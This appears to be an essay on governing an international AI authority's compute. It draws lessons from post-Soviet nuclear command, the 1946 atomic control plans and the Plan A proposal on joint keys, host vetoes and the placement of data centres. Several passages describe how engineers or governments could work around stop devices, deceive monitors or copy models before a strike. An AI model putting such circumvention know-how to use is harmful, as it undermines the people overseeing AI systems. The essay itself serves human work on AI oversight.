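According to *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022), the Soviet Union left about 29,000 nuclear weapons in four new states when it broke up in December 1991. More than two thirds were in Russia, but Ukraine had the third-largest arsenal in the world, with 176 long-range missiles carrying 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers and about 2,600 smaller weapons. Kazakhstan had 104 long-range missiles and Belarus had 81.

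The four states had just joined a loose association, the Commonwealth of Independent States. On 21 December, they signed its agreement *О совместных мерах в отношении ядерного оружия* (1991) in Almaty. It declared that the nuclear weapons of the joint strategic forces protected all the Commonwealth's members. According to Budjeryn's doctoral dissertation, Russia's president would decide on their use with the approval of the other three leaders. The four states were to develop a procedure for this later.

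On 30 December, all eleven members signed another agreement in Minsk. Article 2, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, recognised "the need for joint command of strategic forces". *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995) reports that Russia's president was to decide "in agreement with" the leaders of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, and "in consultation" with the other members. The agreement therefore gave those three leaders a veto on paper.

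The command system stayed as it was. Soviet engineers had built it as a single network, with long underground cables leading to Moscow. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each had a briefcase that produced a code. Equipment combined the three codes into the permission to launch and sent it to the commanders of the missile forces.

When Mikhail Gorbachev resigned as Soviet president on 25 December 1991, his nuclear briefcase went to Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia. Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the forces of the Commonwealth of Independent States, kept the second of the three briefcases, and the commander of the strategic forces probably had the third. None went to Ukraine, Belarus or Kazakhstan. Until May 1992, Shaposhnikov's headquarters also served as Russia's defence ministry.

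The leaders of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine got a special telephone line for consultations. Yeltsin had explained the idea to the US Secretary of State, James Baker, five days before the Almaty agreement, saying that the other leaders "do not understand how these things work" and would be "satisfied with having telephones". Budjeryn calls the line "little more than smoke and mirrors". Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, later told French officials that Yeltsin had decreed that Russia could skip the consultations in an emergency. The decree's text is not available, but that exception would probably cover any decision to use nuclear weapons.

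The missiles could be launched even if no one answered the telephone. The nine states could detect a veto that can be bypassed like this by running a drill in which one required key-holder refuses and engineers check whether the machine goes ahead anyway.

### What Ukraine could block

Ukraine's leaders soon sought a stronger safeguard than a telephone link. In October 1991, before the Soviet Union formally ended, their parliament had claimed the right to ensure that nobody used the nuclear weapons based in Ukraine. In April 1992, it told the government to develop technical means of preventing their use and to staff the strategic units with Ukrainian servicemen. De Andreis and Calogero write that the leaders of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all sought a "key" to the weapons on their territory but did not obtain one.

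President Leonid Kravchuk claimed a partial success. He told the *Daily Telegraph* in September 1992 that he shared a spoken code with General Volodymyr Mikhtiuk, who commanded the rocket army in Ukraine. Kravchuk said Mikhtiuk could not carry out a launch order from Moscow without this code.

The only evidence Budjeryn cites for the code is an interview with Kravchuk, who had good reason to exaggerate his control. Even if the code existed, it restrained General Mikhtiuk rather than the missiles, and he could have ignored it. De Andreis and Calogero also report that Moscow's leaders could bypass lower commanders and fire land-based missiles directly. If a crew tried to launch without authority, an automatic alert would go to a command post near Moscow, which could deactivate the missiles. Moscow therefore had a remote off-switch for missiles in Ukraine, and Kyiv had nothing comparable.

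Ukraine could still have physically obstructed a launch. De Andreis and Calogero give the example of parking a truck on top of a missile silo. But Kyiv would have needed soldiers to obey its orders, and in early 1992 it could not count on that. In February, six bombers flew from a Ukrainian base to Belarus and on to Russia, and never returned. By April, about 12 per cent of the officers in Ukraine had not taken the Ukrainian oath.

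The withdrawal of the smaller nuclear weapons showed how little control Ukraine had over weapons on its own territory. On 12 March 1992, with more than half of them already in Russia, Kravchuk announced that he was stopping the transfers because Ukraine could not tell whether Russia was destroying the weapons. A month later, Yeltsin agreed to let Ukrainian observers watch the weapons being destroyed, and the transfers resumed. On 6 May, Russia announced that the last weapons had left Ukraine. Kravchuk, who was visiting Washington, learned this from journalists. Budjeryn doubts that Ukraine could ever have stopped the transfers.

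Ukraine had more control over the long-range missiles. From April 1992, its defence ministry ran and maintained the bases. But Commonwealth and Russian troops kept custody of the warheads, and the launch codes stayed in Moscow.

### Weapons that Kyiv could trade but not fire

Some Ukrainians thought they could take full control of the weapons. General Volodymyr Tolubko, a member of parliament who had commanded a missile division, said in April 1992 that Ukraine could transfer control from Moscow "quickly and inexpensively". Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) describes George Bogden's finding that Western analysts expected Ukraine to need 12 to 18 months to break the codes and gain full operational control.

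Maintaining the weapons would have been harder. Ukraine had a large missile factory, but it could not make nuclear warheads or enrich uranium and had no test site. Between 75 and 85 per cent of the parts for its missiles came from Russia and Belarus. By November 1992, many of the warheads were nearing the end of their service life. In January 1993, the Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed to arrange Russian technical support for the missiles, according to a Russian participant's account published by the National Security Archive.

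The missiles still gave Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan bargaining power, because they could turn away American inspectors and obstruct the missiles' removal. The United States wanted START, a 1991 treaty with the Soviet Union on reducing long-range nuclear weapons, to remain bilateral, with Russia replacing the Soviet Union. Budjeryn explains that this bargaining power forced the United States to include the other three states. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, all three joined START and promised to give up nuclear weapons.

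Ukraine's parliament then put off ratifying the protocol, and the government asked for compensation and security guarantees. Blair (1993) proposed storing the warheads in Ukrainian depots monitored by American inspectors. This would make Ukraine more confident that the weapons would not join Russia's arsenal and that it would be paid for their uranium.

The joint command ended in June 1993. Russia's defence minister, Pavel Grachev, argued that the Commonwealth was not a state and so could not have the right to control nuclear weapons. Russia formally took over the control it had exercised all along. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons by the end of 1994, and all their warheads were in Russia by 1996, according to the Belfer Center.

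Ukraine received compensation, along with assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia broke its promise when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine had long since given up the weapons that had made the other governments bargain with it.

### From preventing a launch to stopping a machine

The Minsk veto was weak because Moscow ran the equipment and could launch without anyone else's consent. This is a strong reason to build the nine states' keys into the machines. The case also shows that keys can work without custody, at least for a while. Moscow's codes kept Kyiv from firing missiles kept at Ukrainian-run bases in Ukraine.

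Like Moscow, the nine states would hold the keys to machines in someone else's possession. If the authority turned against its members, its engineers could start working around the stop devices at once, and they might need far less than the 12 to 18 months estimated for Ukraine with the missiles. The states would have to get people into the data centres before the engineers succeeded.

Physical custody is more useful for stopping a machine than it was for firing a missile. Ukraine could not launch the missiles without the codes, but it could have blocked a launch by parking a truck on a silo. Similarly, a government can stop a computer by cutting off its power, including any backup supply. Ukraine's inability to launch is therefore little reason not to give states physical access to the authority's machines. The 1946 plans to spread atomic plants among several countries relied on a similar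 kind of physical control.

In other ways, shutting down an AI system is harder than preventing a launch. A missile launches only if several people act and several devices work, so either Thor officer could block a nuclear launch by leaving a key unturned. A computer that is already running, however, keeps running if nobody acts, unless it depends on a running permission that expires. A shutdown must also last and cover every site. Ukraine's missiles and bombers carried less than a fifth of the Soviet Union's long-range warheads, so even a perfect Ukrainian veto would have left Moscow with the rest. Similarly, a government that seized one of the authority's five data centres would leave the other four running.

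NATO's main argument against vetoes, the fear of losing minutes during a nuclear attack, is weaker for a shutdown. Wellerstein suggests that shared control of nuclear weapons could revert to a single person under conditions set in advance, so that an enemy could not stop the group from acting by killing one member. A similar rule would be risky for the AI authority, because it would give a state that wanted sole control of the switch a reason to cut the others off.

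None of these vetoes ever had to stop a launch that another government had ordered, so the cases are better evidence of who controlled the equipment and how governments bargained over it than of how well a veto would work in a crisis.

The nine states need people inside the data centres who can act if the stop device fails. Guards drawn from several member states could control access to the power supply at each centre and cut the power when they receive five valid signatures. The states do not each need custody of a centre, and full custody would let a host shut down its centre alone, which joint keys are meant to prevent.

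The guards' loyalty would then matter as much as it did in Ukraine. Soldiers in the Commonwealth's strategic forces swore allegiance to their own country and to the one where they were stationed, but not to the Commonwealth. The authority's guards should answer to the governments that sent them, and those governments should pay them, so that the authority cannot dismiss them or stop their wages when the order to cut the power arrives.

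## Placing data centres so that host states can stop them

A government could seize a data centre on its own territory even if a few guards from other countries were protecting it, or it could cut the building's cables and power, including the backup supply. This *physical veto* needs no key, so the founders of an AI authority would give a veto to every country that hosted its machines, even if they did not intend to. They could, however, spread the machines so that stopping the authority would take several hosts acting together.

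### The atomic plants of 1946

American officials worked on a similar problem when only the United States had atomic bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), written for the State Department, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs.

The planners accepted that a host could take such a plant by force. A United Nations guard would be "little more than a token" against the host's army. They relied instead on a "strategic balance" in where the plants stood:

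1. A government seizes the plants on its territory. Only the authority may run such plants, so everyone understands what the seizure means.
2. The government then needs a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.
3. Other governments have similar plants within their own borders and can use the time to prepare their defence.
4. A government that expects this response has little reason to seize the plants.

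To lengthen the warning, the authority would keep its stockpiles small and, where practicable, "denature" the material to make it unsuitable for bombs.

The balance had an economic cost. The plants would also produce heat and electricity, which some countries needed more than others, but *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed allocating the plants among countries on strategic grounds, so that no country would fear its neighbour's. Each host could choose the site within its borders.

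Spreading the plants across countries would also have taken years, because the existing American plants would stay where they were while the authority built others abroad. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured its American readers that the United States would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down in the meantime. Other governments could see this too, which gave them a reason to distrust the plan. An AI authority that began by taking over existing data centres would have the same problem.

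### Location and the veto in the Baruch talks

Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the UN in June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the idea of spreading the plants around the world but relied less on the warning that a seizure would give. A government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Baruch therefore wanted swift punishment for violations, including seizures, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto it.

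The original planners had opposed this. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history written for Congress, recounts that they thought sanctions unworkable and conceded that their own plan was only a warning device. One of them imagined that if a country called Ruritania seized a plant, the other members would go to war and their planes would bomb the plant first.

If the plants were evenly spread, each government could respond to a seizure without asking anyone, whereas punishment by the Security Council needed a vote, which the violator or its ally could block unless the veto was removed. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, said that abandoning the unanimity of the great powers would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal". In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to let the control body take some decisions by majority vote, but the United States did not explore the offer.

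The location of plants caused less trouble than their ownership. In September 1947 most members of the UN's atomic commission agreed that the treaty rather than the authority should fix how plants and stockpiles were distributed, because their distribution affected the security of the whole world. The Soviet Union had a more basic objection to international ownership of the plants, which Gromyko called "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". The talks ended in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

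The failure of the Baruch Plan talks is weak evidence against spreading atomic plants across countries, because the Soviet leadership may not have wanted any agreement. According to the University of Maryland's introduction to the Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

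The comparison between nuclear plants and data centres is weakest on timing. A government that seized a nuclear plant would still have a year's work to do, but one that seized a running data centre might use the machines the same day. Encrypted models and chips that need permission to run would slow it, much as denaturing was meant to slow the misuse of nuclear material. Baruch warned that the public overestimated denaturing, and chip locks may also prove weaker than their designers hope once a government can examine the chips in its laboratories.

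### Five hosts with unequal shares

Suppose five countries host all of the authority's computing power, or *compute*. A has 40 per cent, B has 20, C and D have 15 each, and E has 10. The authority needs 70 per cent to do its work, and can move that work freely between sites.

If A switches off its machines, 60 per cent remains and the authority stops. No other host can stop it alone. If B switches off its machines, for example, 80 per cent remains.

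If better software halves the compute the authority needs, to 35 per cent, A and B together can no longer stop it, because the other three hosts still have 40 per cent. Stopping it then takes three hosts, including A, because A's 40 per cent is enough to keep the authority running even if B, C, D and E all switch off their machines.

| Compute the authority needs | Smallest groups of hosts that can stop it |
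|---|---|
| 70% | A alone; B with C or D; C, D and E |
| 50% | A with B, C or D; B, C, D and E |
| 35% | A and B with any one other; A, C and D |
| 17.5% | A and B with any two others |
| 8.75% | All five |

Between the first row and the third, A goes from being able to shut down an authority that everyone else wants to keep to being able to protect one that everyone else wants to stop, although no machines have moved.

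To avoid both dangers, the largest host's share, h, has to satisfy two conditions. If the authority needs a share r of the compute, then:

h ≤ 1 − r, so that the largest host cannot stop the authority alone

h < r, so that the largest host cannot keep it running alone

With a 40 per cent host, r must therefore be above 40 per cent and no higher than 60.

Spare capacity has the same effect as better software. If the authority expands every site by half, the share of total capacity it needs falls from 70 per cent to 47. Each addition makes the authority harder to stop, though engineers can give good reasons for the extra machines, such as covering repairs or busy periods.

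The table would also be misleading if some work could not move between sites. If the licensing service ran only in E, that country could stop all licensing despite hosting only a tenth of the compute. The opposite problem arises if the authority can drop less urgent work in an emergency. Suppose licensing needs only 5 per cent of the compute and every site has a copy of the program. Any one site could then keep licensing going, so stopping it would take all five hosts. The founders should do this calculation separately for each system. They could also limit the most dangerous systems to two or three sites, so that fewer hosts would have to act, though none of the hosts could shut down a copy running in a sixth country.

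### Where the compute is now

Compute today is much more concentrated than in this example. In April 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China 15 per cent. Its list covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total. Plan A, a proposal for an international AI agreement, and its critics both say the United States was still well ahead in July 2026. Plan A's scenario gives the United States 80 per cent before the agreement, China 8 and everyone else 12. These figures are assumptions, but they fit Epoch AI's estimate.

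If an authority used existing data centres in those proportions and needed 70 per cent of its compute to operate, the United States could stop it alone, but all the other countries together could not, because the 80 per cent in the United States would still be running. To change this, the founders would have to build new centres in other countries or move many chips there.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, estimates in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that large data centres hold about 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress. A government would therefore usually know which buildings to disconnect.

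### Data centres that rivals can destroy

Some strategists would make data centres easy for rival powers to attack. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect rivals to sabotage the project. To keep such attacks from turning into a wider war, governments would build AI data centres far from cities, make them more transparent, and tell one another in advance how they would escalate. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy also favours remote sites.

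Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out in July 2026, goes further. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. They make AI research public but keep building data centres. To discourage cheating, each makes its new machines vulnerable to the other, an arrangement the plan calls *mutually assured compute destruction*. It has two parts:

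- American chips stop working unless they keep receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips need a code from the United States. This is a running permission with a rival as the only key-holder.
- The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily seize them, and China builds its own in Canada, within reach of the United States.

The second part is a backup in case someone gets around the codes. Kokotajlo expects the staff of a data centre to destroy its chips if a rival's troops approach, so that neither side ends up with them. This would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington, though Kokotajlo concedes that it still might.

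Placing data centres near the rival is meant to make the outcome predictable if the agreement collapses. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by another member of the team, argues that if the data centres were further away, their owner might try to defend them, or the rival might decide they were not worth destroying. After a collapse, each side would fall back on a smaller reserve of chips the agreement had left in "cold storage".

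### If the agreement collapses

The number of data centres the plan allows may be its most dangerous feature. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares them to a city's fire defences built of dry wood. The agreement slows the development of AI software while compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement then broke down, companies could use all those chips to make AI improve itself very quickly.

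This criticism is based on an estimate that ten times as much compute makes such an "intelligence explosion" about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 25 times as fast, so a year-long process would take two weeks. By 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast and might be over in a day.

These figures are very uncertain. Larsen (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimates the effect of a tenfold change in compute at a factor of six, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8, in *Plan A*, a list of open questions. For a hundredfold increase, that range implies a factor of 12 to 64. A reader commenting on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* adds that some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many chips there are. This makes the one-day figure doubtful, but even a few weeks would leave governments little time to respond.

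Forethought doubts that the threat of destruction would work at that speed. A cheater might deceive the monitors for several days, or copy its models elsewhere before the attack. It might also have secretly disabled the codes and sent troops to defend its data centres. A third power would add to the difficulty, because if Europe put some of its machines within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

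The greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. It would lose its own data centres when the cheater retaliated, and it might also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheater from rebuilding. Suppose losing its own compute would do a country 100 units of harm, and letting a rival win would do 1,000. An attack that is certain to stop the rival is worthwhile if the chance that the rival is about to win exceeds 10 per cent. If the attack has only an even chance of working, that threshold rises to 20 per cent. If the economy later depends so heavily on AI that losing the compute would do 500 units of harm, an attack with an even chance of working is not worthwhile even when the rival is certain to win unless stopped.

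Kokotajlo replies that a state should stand to lose a great deal by acting, because otherwise governments would threaten one another's data centres over tariffs. Public records of what every centre is doing would expose a violation quickly, and a major power would still act if it faced something worse than losing its compute. This reply addresses the worry that states would make threats over trivial disputes better than the worry that they would hesitate to act. As the economy depends more on AI, a government will need stronger evidence before it acts and may have less time to collect it.

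*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts that extra compute could make a failed slowdown worse than no slowdown. It cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years, equivalent to about 7 per cent a year.

Forethought leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. One drawback is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Another is that larger models whose reasoning people can read may be safer than smaller ones whose reasoning is hidden. Larsen agrees that limiting compute might be easier to enforce and would like someone to work out that version.

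An authority that only monitors and licenses would not need enough compute to train the most advanced models, so it could avoid much of this problem. Founders who expect their institution to fail one day have a good reason to keep its data centres small.

### Deciding before anyone strikes

Plan A describes in detail how each power could destroy the other's machines, but says little about how they would settle a dispute before resorting to that. This is the main objection in the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company develops a technique that American regulators consider dangerous, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until China agrees to a ban. The essay asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and argues that governments sign agreements largely to avoid settling disputes in this way.

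Governments might also use the threat for purposes unrelated to safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' data centres. The scenario's figures, however, suggest that the United States could be tempted instead. By 2040 it has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent, but the reserves in cold storage keep the old ratio of ten to one in America's favour. Destroying the data centres would therefore greatly increase the American lead.

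The essay adds that nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear signal, because radar can detect missiles in flight, whereas evidence of a dangerous AI project might consist of experts disagreeing about what a training run will produce.

A member of the Plan A team replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and decided to let governments handle disputes case by case. The team member argued that openness and mutual vulnerability would still improve on the present, and said the team would welcome a better decision procedure. The critic answered that the lack of one would discourage governments from signing. That seems right, at least for governments that would have to expose a large part of their economies to a rival.

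Joint keys could fill part of this gap. Nine states could require five signatures before anyone withheld a code or cut off a data centre, and let a smaller group order a short pause. But the United States and China might refuse to be outvoted, and a very fast intelligence explosion might not leave time for a vote.

The countries that provide the land have even less say. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic summary, describes countries other than the United States and China as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", though they would host data centres and share in the wealth. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states.

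Kokotajlo answers that if Canada refuses, some other country will accept. Mongolia, which has almost no AI industry, could ask for money, access to information about the data centres, or part ownership. But a host could bargain again once the machines are running. Mongolia could threaten to cut the power to most of America's new compute, even without a vote.

### When the law reaches the machines first

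Governments can sometimes control a data centre without using soldiers, by giving orders to the company that owns it, supplies its software or employs its staff.

SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages between the world's banks. In 2001 it stored copies of its messages at two centres, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States. After the attacks of 11 September, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain records from the American centre, including records of payments between Europeans. The public learned of this from newspapers in 2006. SWIFT said it had to obey the subpoenas and had negotiated limits on how the Treasury could use the data.

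SWIFT then opened a centre in Switzerland and, from the beginning of 2010, kept messages sent within Europe out of its American centre. The United States now needed Europe's cooperation to see them, which gave Europe something to bargain with. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement on access that February and accepted a revised one in July, under which the EU's police agency, Europol, checks each American request. But SWIFT remained subject to European law, and in 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks because an EU regulation required it to.

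The International Criminal Court sits in The Hague but depended on software from Microsoft, an American company. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

Microsoft said that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court as a whole. Public reports leave unclear who decided to disconnect him. Whoever it was, American sanctions had disrupted the work of an official in the Netherlands, and later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

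Suppose the AI authority's five data centres stood in five countries but one American company ran them all. The largest host might have 20 per cent of the compute on its territory, but an American court order or sanction could affect all five centres. The founders should therefore calculate each government's share of the compute twice, once by territory and once by the companies its laws can reach, and apply the two conditions for the largest host to both figures.

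### Choosing the hosts

A country with advanced AI companies would gain most from seizing the authority's machines, because its engineers could use them immediately. It might also want to disable the authority's monitoring while one of its companies broke the rules. A country without an AI industry would gain less, but a stronger neighbour could seize the machines instead. In Plan A's figures for 2040, China's share of the world's compute would rise from 20 to 55 per cent if it captured all of America's machines intact. If the founders put data centres in weak countries, they need a reliable way to make captured chips useless, and they must prevent the staff who control that mechanism from using it to blackmail member states.

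A host state is less likely to start a war by shutting down a data centre than a rival is by attacking it. The host can disconnect a building on its own territory without sending troops across a border, whereas an attack on an American data centre in Mongolia is also an attack on Mongolia. Placing data centres in remote areas would reduce civilian deaths in such an attack, but might make governments more willing to order one. The host's own officials would also take longer to reach them.

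The remaining danger is that hosts have more power than their votes give them. If five of the nine states each hosted a fifth of the compute, and the authority needed 70 per cent of it to run, any two hosts could stop the authority, even though a shutdown order takes five signatures. The four states without a data centre would have no physical way to stop it.

Nine equal centres, one in each state, would remove this difference. If the authority needed half of its compute to operate, stopping it would take five hosts, because cutting off four centres would leave five ninths running. The physical veto would then follow the same five-of-nine rule as the keys, and would give the states another way to stop the authority if its engineers had disabled them. The treaty could still forbid hosts to cut off a centre without five signatures. A host could break that rule, but everyone would see the breach,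 as with the seizure of an atomic plant.

Nine small centres would cost more than five large ones and give intruders more buildings to attack. They would match the voting rule only while the authority needed half of its compute. If better software reduced that need to a quarter, stopping the authority would take seven hosts instead of five. The authority would have to give up half of its machines to restore the match, so the treaty should require regular reviews and cap the authority's compute at twice what it needs.
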